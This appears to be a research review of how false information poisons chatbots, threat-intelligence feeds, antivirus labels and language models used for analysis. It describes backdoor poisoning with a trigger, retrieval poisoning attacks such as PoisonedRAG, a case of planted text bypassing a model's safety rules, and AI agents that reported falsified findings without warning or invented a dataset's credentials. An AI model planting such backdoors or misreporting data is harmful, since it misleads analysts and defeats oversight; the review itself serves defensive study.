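Later tests have produced very different rates, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied chatbots' citations of Russian state media (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*; The Insider, *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested a range of chatbots on current news, and its *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) examined Anthropic's chatbot Claude separately. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reported a small test by the German broadcaster NDR. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose data voids for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

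| Test | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, to four chatbots | Nearly 20% of answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news, to eleven chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, in innocent and leading prompts, to Claude | 3 of 20 answers repeated the claim |
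| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | 2 answers named Pravda as a source |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage, to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each repeated contested or false claims |

ISD's figure includes citations of any kind, so it may include answers that cite Russian state media accurately to explain what the Russian government claims. GDI's figure does measure how often models repeat claims, but only on topics chosen because they lacked reliable coverage, so it doesn't predict how often an ordinary question will produce a false answer. It also combines contested claims with false ones. Even so, such a high rate with recent models supports the view that data voids are a serious weakness that newer models still have.

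Marchl and colleagues call their result a sharp increase, because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4 per cent of answers to similar prompts in seven earlier audits. Three answers out of twenty are too few to establish a trend. If the answers were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

Claude confirmed a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the river Tisza to avoid military service. It cited a Pravda site and a June 2024 article from RT, a Russian state-funded outlet. The RT article did not mention 450 deaths a month. It gave a total of 45, which was accurate when it was published. Claude also repeated a fabricated report that bore the logo of the French magazine Le Point, citing a Pravda site without apparently checking the magazine's own. In both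 cases the original forger had used a respected organisation's name, and the Pravda network had supplied copies for a search to find. Unlike the hijackers who broke into AP's account, the forgers did not need to break into Human Rights Watch or Le Point.

Euronews (2026) reports that Policy Genome asked Western, Russian and Chinese chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation and found that the user's language also affected how likely they were to give a false or propagandistic answer. The most extreme result came from Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, which supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers in Russian, according to Centrum.cz. An analyst who asks the same question in two languages may therefore get two different answers, and tests in English alone could miss this.

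Nobody has yet reliably counted how many people receive such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The researchers multiplied survey figures on the use of chatbots for news by each country's population, the share of Google searches about Ukraine and further estimates, so an error at any step carries through to the total.

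### What is known about the network's intent

The evidence that Pravda's operators are writing for chatbots is circumstantial. The sites have few readers, publish in enormous quantities and, according to Viginum, use techniques that raise their position in search results. But those techniques also attract human readers, and a failed propaganda site would have few readers too. The network began publishing seven months before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots were probably not its original target, though its operators could have changed their aims since.

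NewsGuard also relies on remarks by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remarks are direct evidence of his own hopes, but NewsGuard does not identify him as one of Pravda's operators.

The evidence of intent is stronger for the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the company's leaked plans, which included imitations of Wikipedia, reference sites built for AI developers to collect, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, some Russian propagandists are trying to poison the data that language models use. They do not show that Pravda's operators share this aim or that the Social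 Design Agency met its quotas. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### From public chatbots to a ministry's model

None of these tests examined a model used by an intelligence service, and such a model could differ considerably from those tested. In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on false claims about the war in Iran. Le Chat repeated them 50 per cent of the time in English and 56.6 per cent in French, according to *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026). The French armed forces ministry also uses Mistral's technology, but said that its version was a completely different, customised tool. A customised tool that searches only documents its owner has selected cannot retrieve Pravda's articles from the open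 web, although they might still have been in its training data.

The low rates in the academic test offer little reassurance to a ministry whose model does search the web. Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users are unlikely to meet Pravda's claims because they rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. Intelligence analysts often ask such questions. One of the study's niche questions was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy, and an analyst might have good reason to ask that before any reliable outlet had covered the claim.

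Blocking known propaganda sites protects a model from the claims on those sites but not from the same claims elsewhere. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, removed Pravda's domains from its training data. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders had checked for support of Russian propaganda narratives. The blocklist missed most of the supporting pages because many of them were on mainstream sites.

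Software that read the pages did better. The best language model scored 0.73, where 1 would mean finding every page that supported a propaganda claim, with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a claim for pages that endorsed it. A filter with this fault could discard fact-checks along with the propaganda, leaving the ministry's model with even fewer reliable sources on the topic.

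## False reports in shared cyber-threat feeds

Security companies warn each other about new threats because none of them sees every attack. They exchange suspicious files, lists of addresses that criminals use, and written reports on attackers' methods. Software turns these feeds into alerts or blocks, often before a person has checked the warning. A false label in a shared feed goes directly to this software, while propagandists must rely on a chatbot finding their articles.

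### How one company's label becomes another's evidence

Many suspicious files pass through VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with dozens of antivirus programs and shares the results with the companies that make the programs. If several programs flag a file and one does not, VirusTotal may send the file to the company that makes that program. The company can then add the file to its database of malware, or malicious software, and its customers' computers will quarantine any matching file so that it cannot run.

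*‘Data Poisoning’*, by Mahlangu, January and colleagues, describes a trial system in South Africa that collected records of phishing sites and malware from public lists. It started with 2,562,011 records and had 1,175,552 left after removing duplicates and empty entries. It then showed administrators the ten network addresses they should watch most closely. The system also rated each source from 0 to 10 by how often other security systems used it. Frequent use is a poor measure of accuracy, and an adversary would most want to corrupt the most widely used lists.

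Sharing saves a lot of work. According to ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), virus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of samples a day, so software had to handle as many as possible. But if one company adopts another's label without examining the file, the two labels count as only one piece of evidence. Someone who sees both on VirusTotal can't tell that one is a copy. Companies also license each other's detection software, so two products may agree because they contain the same program.

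Antivirus companies also had a commercial reason to copy. In its post *On the way to better testing*, the antivirus company Kaspersky blamed the product tests that computer magazines commissioned. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far more than anyone could examine, so testers classified many of them by the supplier's reputation or by how many scanners flagged them. ESET mentions a test that checked its files by whether four or more scanners detected them. Under that rule, a company that correctly passed a harmless file would lose marks if four rivals had wrongly flagged it.

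The testers' data could be unreliable too. The testing organisation AV-Comparatives reported in its *File Detection Test August 2010* (2010) that some data shared within the industry seemed "poisoned" with clean files listed as widespread malware. It removed the files and said it would investigate. Honest errors and copying could have produced the same result as an attack.

### Twenty harmless files

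A German computer magazine tested how far the copying had gone. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to label it malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging it.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version, which it presented to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, and as many as 14 companies flagged a single file. Some later accounts confuse these details. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), for example, attributes the ten files to the German magazine.

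The other ten files should have served as a comparison. If nobody had flagged them, it would be almost certain that Kaspersky's labels caused the false detections. But Kaspersky's post does not give the result for those ten. The company accepts in the post that aggressive heuristics (rules for flagging files with suspicious features) probably caused some of the detections.

ESET, whose own product had flagged none of the files, thought the result was weaker than it sounded. Several companies had flagged only one or two files. Another had flagged them all, but only in its online scanner and only as "suspicious", which ESET considered a defensible temporary label. But ESET agreed that companies needed to check what they received, because otherwise one false detection could spread quickly through the industry.

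Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, tried a similar experiment without a false label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified harmless files to testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web never flagged them. The first seven had no Dr.Web label to copy, so at least some products could flag harmless files on their own. The later rise is consistent with copying, but Sharov gave his account more than three years after the experiment.

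Kaspersky's own product also adopted a false label. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* describes a harmless file that Panda had set its servers to detect so customers could check that their online scanning worked. Within days Kaspersky was flagging the file too, though it had removed the detection by June 2010, according to Panda Security (2010). Kaspersky had already acknowledged in its post that other companies' scanners sometimes influenced its verdicts.

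Kaspersky's experiment may have caused false alarms, although the company told SecurityWeek in 2015 that it could not have, because the 20 files were useless as well as harmless. ESET cited an article suggesting that at least two products had later flagged a simple program built with the same tools and settings. If Kaspersky's labels were responsible, those products were flagging a feature that other harmless programs might share.

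### Doctored files, and an accusation nobody has proved

In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined their printer software. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of a legitimate file. Microsoft had correctly classified the altered copy as malicious, but its program then quarantined the genuine file because the two looked alike. Batchelder told Reuters that over the next few months his team found thousands of good files altered in the same way.

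Kaspersky had suffered a similar attack in November 2012. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) says in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that his company had spent several months receiving altered copies of programs from the gaming platform Steam and the internet services Mail.ru and QQ. It stored several dozen of them as malware in a trusted database. These copies did no visible damage until the programs' owners released updates, which the scanner compared with them and wrongly flagged.

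In August 2015, Reuters reported an allegation by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly carried out attacks of this kind on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that researchers had spent weeks or months at a time working out how to make rivals' products flag good files. They also said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he thought were copying his software.

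Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors, and its founder called the accusations "complete nonsense". Later that month, when Reuters asked about emails it had obtained, Kaspersky (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and repeated the denial.

Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky all described receiving altered files, which is good evidence that someone attacked the industry. The evidence that Kaspersky was responsible is much weaker. Both accusers were anonymous, neither would describe a specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer files. The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky understood the weakness and resented the copying, which gave it a possible motive but also made it an easy company to suspect. Sharov, whose company competed with Kaspersky, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.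 An Avast executive suspected malware writers who wanted some fun. Security companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in 2013 and considered a rival antivirus company and an attacker learning to evade detection as possible culprits, but they never identified anyone.

Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit. He was more concerned that the industry's systems were "based on trust". By 2015 security executives were telling Reuters that false detections had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had become warier of competitors' verdicts. VirusTotal (2015) had also begun asking large software developers to share their catalogues of files. A scanner with these lists can recognise a genuine printer file even if it has seen a thousand altered copies. But the lists could also protect an infected file if an attacker had broken into the developer's systems before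 the release.

An adversary can also make a real threat look bigger than it is. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, cite a case reported by researchers at the security company McAfee. An attacker uploaded many variants of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, and systems that used its data classified them all as the same ransomware family. Anyone estimating the threat from the number of samples might have concluded that the family was spreading.

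### Fake reports written by GPT-2

Ranade and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2021, concerned written reports. They took GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019, and trained it further on 1,000 articles from the Krebs on Security website, 16,000 entries from a public catalogue of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. The model could then write a false continuation from the first sentence of a real report. Some of its mistakes were basic, such as describing a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group as Russian.

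Ten professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real texts and 28 fake ones. Nobody saw both a real text and the fake based on it. They accepted the fakes as true in 220 of 280 judgements (79 per cent) and the real texts in 206 of 280 (74 per cent). The paper gives their accuracy as 36.8 per cent, but its counts work out to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

The professionals judged about three-quarters of all the texts to be true. This habit may be reasonable in ordinary work, where most reports from a familiar source are genuine, but it gives little protection against a plausible fake. The test also barred search engines, whereas an analyst at work could have looked up the Chinese group and found the error in a minute. The result is therefore a better guide to what happens when analysts are too busy to check.

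The researchers then fed a fake report to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database of named things and the connections between them. The report was about the SolarWinds hack, a real attack in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. The software building the graph recorded two ordinary user actions as techniques the attackers had used. When the researchers queried the database about how the attack worked, it returned these false techniques alongside the true ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

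This was retrieval poisoning, but the researchers demonstrated it with a single example, which does not show how often a fake would survive extraction or how many false entries would change an analyst's decision. The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* uses an airline to illustrate the practical danger. Analysts investigating an invented software bug may neglect a real one that attackers are about to exploit.

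GPT-2 needed extra training to produce convincing security text. By 2025 researchers could get similar material from an ordinary chatbot by asking for it.

### A pipeline from social media post to alert

Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, examined how fake text can affect an automated system for cyber-threat intelligence. They combined features of earlier systems into a pipeline with five stages:

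1. **Data collection.** Software gathers text from social media, blogs, company reports and databases of software flaws.
2. **AI-based analysis.** A model selects the texts about security and extracts details such as products and methods of attack.
3. **Monitoring and validation.** Alerts appear on a dashboard, and an analyst confirms or rejects them.
4. **Threat scoring.** The system rates how severe each threat is and how soon someone should respond.
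5. **Actionability.** The organisation acts on the alerts, searches past ones and may use confirmed alerts to retrain the model.

The experiments tested whether fake reports could pass the classifier in the second stage, and what happened when those reports were then used as training data. They did not test the fourth stage, which produces the threat estimate.

The paper considers three attacks. Evasion makes the classifier accept a text it should reject. Flooding sends so many fakes that analysts struggle to find the real warnings. Both are forms of input injection. Poisoning, a term the paper uses in the narrow sense, puts accepted fakes into the training data.

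The researchers used 31,281 Twitter posts from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 were about security, and 2,000 passages from AnnoCTR, a collection of 400 threat reports from 2020 to 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini rewrite the real security texts to keep the style but remove the security content. A fake might describe an ordinary software upgrade in the style of a warning about a dangerous flaw. Three security professionals reviewed the 11,074 fakes based on Twitter posts and rejected 1,340 that did not look enough like security text, leaving 9,734.

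The target classifier was a specialised neural network from 2020 that sorts posts into "about security" and "not about security". The researchers also asked the two OpenAI models to do the same job. This table gives the percentage of fakes that each one wrongly accepted:

| Classifier | Twitter posts | AnnoCTR, all passages | AnnoCTR, longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 97% | 97% | 96% |
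| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The classifier accepted 9,402 of the Twitter-based fakes, which is 97 per cent of the 9,734 that the professionals had kept and 85 per cent of the original 11,074. Both percentages appear in the paper. The researchers had refined their instructions to the language model until more than 80 per cent of its fakes got past this classifier. The other two models may have done better partly because nobody had tuned the fakes against them, and both now have successors that could give different results.

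These classifiers had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether it was true. Their high error rates show that they relied heavily on how a text looked. But even a perfect classifier would accept a well-informed liar's false report of a serious flaw in a real product, because the report is still about security.

In another test, Shafee and colleagues mixed the 11,074 real security posts with 5,000 ordinary posts and 5,000 fakes. A randomly chosen real security post scored higher than a randomly chosen post from the other two groups only 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Either the fakes usually scored higher than real security posts, or the classifier also did badly on the ordinary posts, but the combined figure doesn't show which.

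For the flooding test, a language model produced 110,740 paraphrases, ten for each real security post. The classifier accepted 97,865 (88 per cent). It also accepted 82 per cent of 23,547 texts in which a program had swapped names and other details for others of the same kind. The paraphrases could repeat a true warning, so the classifier was right to call them security-related. The harm would come from their number, especially if later software counted each version as independent evidence. The study did not test analysts with a flooded dashboard, so it did not measure how many real warnings they would have missed.

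### When the fakes become training data

To test poisoning, the researchers labelled all 9,402 successful fakes as security-related and added them to the classifier's training data over seven rounds. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of real security posts a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

The score fell slowly at first, from 0.93 after 500 fakes to 0.90 after 4,500, when fakes made up about 29 per cent of the training examples labelled as security-related. By the end, they made up 46 per cent of those examples, the score had fallen to 0.57, and the classifier was missing about half of the real security posts. The fakes were not aimed at any particular threat, so the result doesn't show how many an adversary would need to make a model ignore one chosen kind of alert.

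Shafee and colleagues also assumed that human review would let all of these fakes through. The professionals knew the texts were fake and judged whether they resembled security reports, without checking the facts. The researchers then treated each text judged convincing as if an analyst had confirmed it as a real alert, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. An analyst who checked each report before confirming it would have kept many of these fakes out of the training data.

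Shafee and colleagues recommend checking facts before text enters the rest of the pipeline. Software could check the age and posting habits of the account behind a post, and look for signs that the account is automated. It could also compare claims with public catalogues of software flaws and attack methods, look for contradictions, and judge the sections of a long report separately. They do not test these defences, and they warn that fact-checking would not stop a flood of plausible paraphrases.

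A filter that accepts only claims with a matching entry in an official catalogue would reject genuine early warnings as well as fake ones. Earlier research that the paper cites found relevant posts on Twitter up to 148 days before the flaws appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. Looking for the same claim elsewhere can let false reports through. Kaspersky's ten files would have passed that check once other companies had copied the labels.

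### The cost of accepting only trusted sources

A defender could instead collect reports only from approved sources. Strangers could no longer get fake posts into the system just by publishing them, and analysts would have fewer false alarms to investigate. But the approved sources would become priority feeds, so a mistake or a break-in at one of them would do more damage. If many organisations approved the same few sources, they could all make the same wrong decision at once and take their agreement as confirmation that it was right.

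The list of approved sources also needs maintenance. Shafee and colleagues point out that a source can become less accurate or fall under an adversary's control after approval. News reports and threat feeds may repeat criminals' claims of a data breach before anyone verifies them. The paper cites one such claim about the car-hire company Europcar, which said in January 2024 that the supposed data on 50 million users was fake.

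Mahlangu and colleagues' system helps protect stored records from tampering after they arrive from a trusted source. It calculates a digital fingerprint for each stored group of records, then encrypts the records. If someone alters them later, the fingerprint no longer matches and an administrator receives an alert. However, a record that was false when it arrived gets a valid fingerprint like any other. The researchers acknowledge that their solution depends on trusted sources and would work very differently if those sources supplied poisoned data.

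How much of this risk to accept depends on the user. Shafee and colleagues suggest that a national security team may find it worthwhile to search criminal forums for early signs of an attack, even if many of the posts are false. A hospital or bank usually needs verified warnings, because a false one could lead it to shut down a system that patients or customers are using.

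## Poisoned documents in language models used for analysis

The classifier that learned from fake security posts only sorted text into two groups, but a language model can also summarise a week of reports or answer an analyst's questions about them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list intelligence analysis among the purposes of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts, whose potential value rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. False documents can affect a language model during training or when it retrieves them to answer a question. A small number can be enough in both cases, although most of the experiments involve tasks much simpler than judging a threat.

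### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data.

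The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and to produce gibberish after it.

To measure the effect, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test passages and calculated the perplexity of what each model wrote next. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the average rise was more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

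The researchers found a similar pattern when the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a particular job. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time. The number was about the same whether the fine-tuning data contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

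### A fixed number and a fixed share

Earlier experiments generally assumed that an adversary controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, poisoning the smallest model would take about 7,000 documents of this length, and poisoning the largest would take about 155,000. The largest model would be much safer, because few adversaries could get that many documents into its training data. If 250 documents are enough for both, adding clean text does not dilute the attack. A developer who collects more of the web might be more likely to pick up the poisoned pages.

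Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected by dilution because they can learn from fewer examples. The trigger's rarity probably also limits the effect of dilution. If the trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, training on more of that text gives a model no evidence about what should follow it.

A subtle bias in threat judgements would not have this advantage. Suppose an adversary wants a model to underestimate the chance that one country will attack its neighbour. The model's training data may include many thousands of genuine articles about the two countries, and 250 false ones would have to compete with them. The number needed could therefore grow with the amount of genuine coverage. The bias would also have to affect many differently worded questions without making the answers look strange, which is harder than producing gibberish after a fixed trigger. Anthropic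 says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers found complex behaviour harder to plant.

Later training could also weaken a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through the full process that turns a newly trained model into an assistant. In a smaller test, they trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the German backdoor, and similar training almost removed it from the other model. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who did not know about a backdoor could not choose examples so precisely.

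The adversary's main difficulty may be getting any documents into the training data. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which an outsider apparently overcame this difficulty. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The case suggests that outsiders can influence a widely used model, but it did not involve biased judgements about the world.

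Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because ordinary tests should reveal it fairly easily. That is plausible if the bias affects answers on many subjects. A bias about one border would be harder to detect, because the ministry can check the model's estimates against only a handful of past raids.

### A model that dismissed Alice's alerts

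Fine-tuning gives an adversary a more direct way to change a security judgement, because the training data is smaller and already concerns the task. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure company that uses a language model to sort alerts. The team downloads a version of its model that someone else has fine-tuned, because it scores better on a security test. That person has also trained it to dismiss every alert from one user, Alice.

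The researchers created 1,000 simple alerts about suspicious programs on users' computers, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. They then created 200 malicious alerts from Alice, labelled them all harmless, added 100 to the training data and kept the other 100 for testing. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, to answer only "benign" or "malicious".

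| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on general alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the results as a perfect backdoor inside a model that still looks like an improvement, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Since 85 per cent of the general alerts were harmless, a model that called every alert harmless would have scored about 85 per cent, close to both poisoned models' scores. Qwen's accuracy scores before fine-tuning and after poisoning also add up to exactly 100 per cent, as they would if the model had called every alert malicious at first and every alert harmless after poisoning.

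If so, the poisoning broke the models rather than teaching them to treat Alice differently. The paper does not report how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts from other users, a figure that would settle the question. A team that checked this figure would quickly notice a model that dismissed everything, but could miss one that dismissed only Alice's alerts unless the test included malicious alerts from her.

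Even the unpoisoned version of Qwen dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts. A team that discovered the missed alerts might therefore not know whether its model had been poisoned or just performed poorly.

Karlsen and Eilertsen recommend considering the reputation of a model's supplier, taking extra care with fine-tuned versions, and looking beyond accuracy scores. They also call for a risk assessment before a model makes automated decisions. They did not test any of these controls. They acknowledge that their alerts were much simpler than real security records, so the percentages do not show how a working system would perform.

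### How five passages can outweigh millions

An adversary who cannot affect a model's training may still be able to affect what it reads before answering. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a library for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The search program first converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. A common way to score the match between a question with list q and a passage with list t is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results:

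score = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

The system passes only the highest-scoring passages to the model, often about five, and the rest of the library has no effect on the answer. An adversary therefore needs to outnumber the genuine passages only among those five, which may be easy even if the library contains millions.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a library of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They chose 100 factual questions with short answers and picked a false answer to each, such as the head of Apple for a question about who runs OpenAI. They wrote five false passages for each question and added them to the library, without using any knowledge of its contents or of the search program. The system gave the chosen false answer to 97 per cent of the questions. With two other libraries of 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, it did so for 99 and 91 per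 cent respectively.

A false passage had to match the question well enough for the search program to select it, and it had to lead the model to give the false answer. When the researchers planted passages that matched the questions but did not support the false answers, the system gave those answers only 3 per cent of the time. Plain false statements, with nothing added to improve the match, succeeded 69 per cent of the time in the first library and every time in the second. A false article can therefore work without special preparation, particularly on topics that few genuine passages cover. This may help explain why some chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network's copied articles.

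The 97 per cent result came from conditions that favoured the adversary. The researchers planted five passages for each question and the system read only five, so nearly everything the model read supported the false answer. When the system read more than five, the additional passages were genuine and the attack became less successful. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when false passages outnumber correct ones among those the system selects. It proposes CorruptRAG as a more practical alternative.

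Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared thirteen attacks and seven defences. They tested each attack on standard libraries and then on expanded ones with more passages that gave the correct answers. The extra passages made most attacks much less successful. These results are for one set of questions with a moderate number of extra passages:

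| Attack | Intended result | Success in standard library | Success in expanded library |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | A chosen false answer | 62% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG, one version | A chosen false answer | 88% | 50% |
| JamInject | A refusal to answer | 85% | 3% |

PoisonedRAG's 62 per cent is lower than the 97 per cent in the original experiment, but the two studies judged the answers differently. The comparison between the two libraries is more useful, because Zhang and colleagues used the same method for both. It suggests that a ministry can protect itself on well-documented subjects by keeping plenty of accurate reports in its library. It will have fewer such reports on new or secret subjects. An attack that makes the model refuse to answer could be especially useful to an adversary who wants to hide a real threat, since the analyst may take the refusal to mean that the library contains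 nothing relevant.

Programs that detect poisoned passages had little effect on most attacks. Defences that combined detection with changes to the model's instructions worked best, but they stopped only part of the damage. More elaborate systems, including ones that search repeatedly before answering, were also vulnerable, although attacks succeeded less often when the system decided whether to search. *InceptionRAG* (2026) tests a new attack against five defences that try to remove malicious passages before the model reads them.

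### When the library prefers trusted sources

A system can also rank search results partly by source. Suppose the ministry scores each passage from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a question, then multiplies that score by a source weight of 1 for its own archive or 0.5 for the open web. A forged web article with a match score of 0.9 would drop to 0.45. If the archive contains five reports with match scores above 0.45, they take all five places and the model doesn't read the forgery.

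The protection depends on the archive having enough relevant reports. If it has only two, web articles fill the other three places. An adversary who has written three well-matched forgeries could then supply most of what the model reads, even though the ministry trusts the web only half as much as its archive.

Weighting the archive above news sources becomes a disadvantage if the adversary gets a false report into the archive, perhaps through an allied service that shares its reporting. With a match score of only 0.5, that report would rank above an accurate news article with a score of 0.9. Without the weights, the article would rank first and might make the analyst suspicious. The weights therefore help keep contrary evidence from the model.

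Zou and colleagues note that an employee could carry out their attack by poisoning a private library, so closing the archive to outsiders would not be enough. The ministry could reserve one or two of the five places for passages from other sources, so that a false report in the archive would at least appear beside a contradictory one. This would also let forged web articles back in, so the model's output would have to show the analyst that the sources disagreed instead of presenting only one version.

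### AI agents and altered datasets

Some language models now choose their own sources. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding data, running calculations and writing a report. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether an adversary could change an agent's conclusions by leaving an altered dataset where the agent might find it. This is a form of retrieval poisoning, which they call "indirect data poisoning".

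The experiment used three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7; OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5; and Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave them questions on five subjects:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility in Europe
- race and traffic stops in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars in California
- the effect of generative AI on people's motivation

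For each subject, one researcher took a real dataset and made two false versions that supported opposite conclusions. The changes included invented records, altered values and misleading descriptions. Another researcher separately wrote the questions, which did not mention any dataset.

The researchers put the altered files on four platforms where scientists share data: GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They kept the files private to avoid misleading anyone else, but made them look public to the agents. They tested only one false version at a time. They ran each combination of agent, subject, false version and question style five times, for a total of 450 runs.

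The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84 per cent of the runs. In 223 runs, or just under 50 per cent, the final report contained the false findings without warning about the data. Another 10 per cent included false findings but raised doubts about them. Gemini accepted the false findings without warning in 62 per cent of its runs, Claude in 55 per cent and Codex in 31 per cent. The two opposing versions worked about equally well, so the agents were not just accepting data that matched their expectations.

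The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs, or 6 per cent. In 23 of those, they blamed poor methods or reporting errors, and they suspected deliberate manipulation in only four. Some agents made the false data sound more credible than its description did. One said that the altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose authors had published their plan in advance, although nothing in the file indicated this. Others questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset after reading criticism of it that the researchers had planted with the false one. An agent that found both versions could therefore reject the genuine one.

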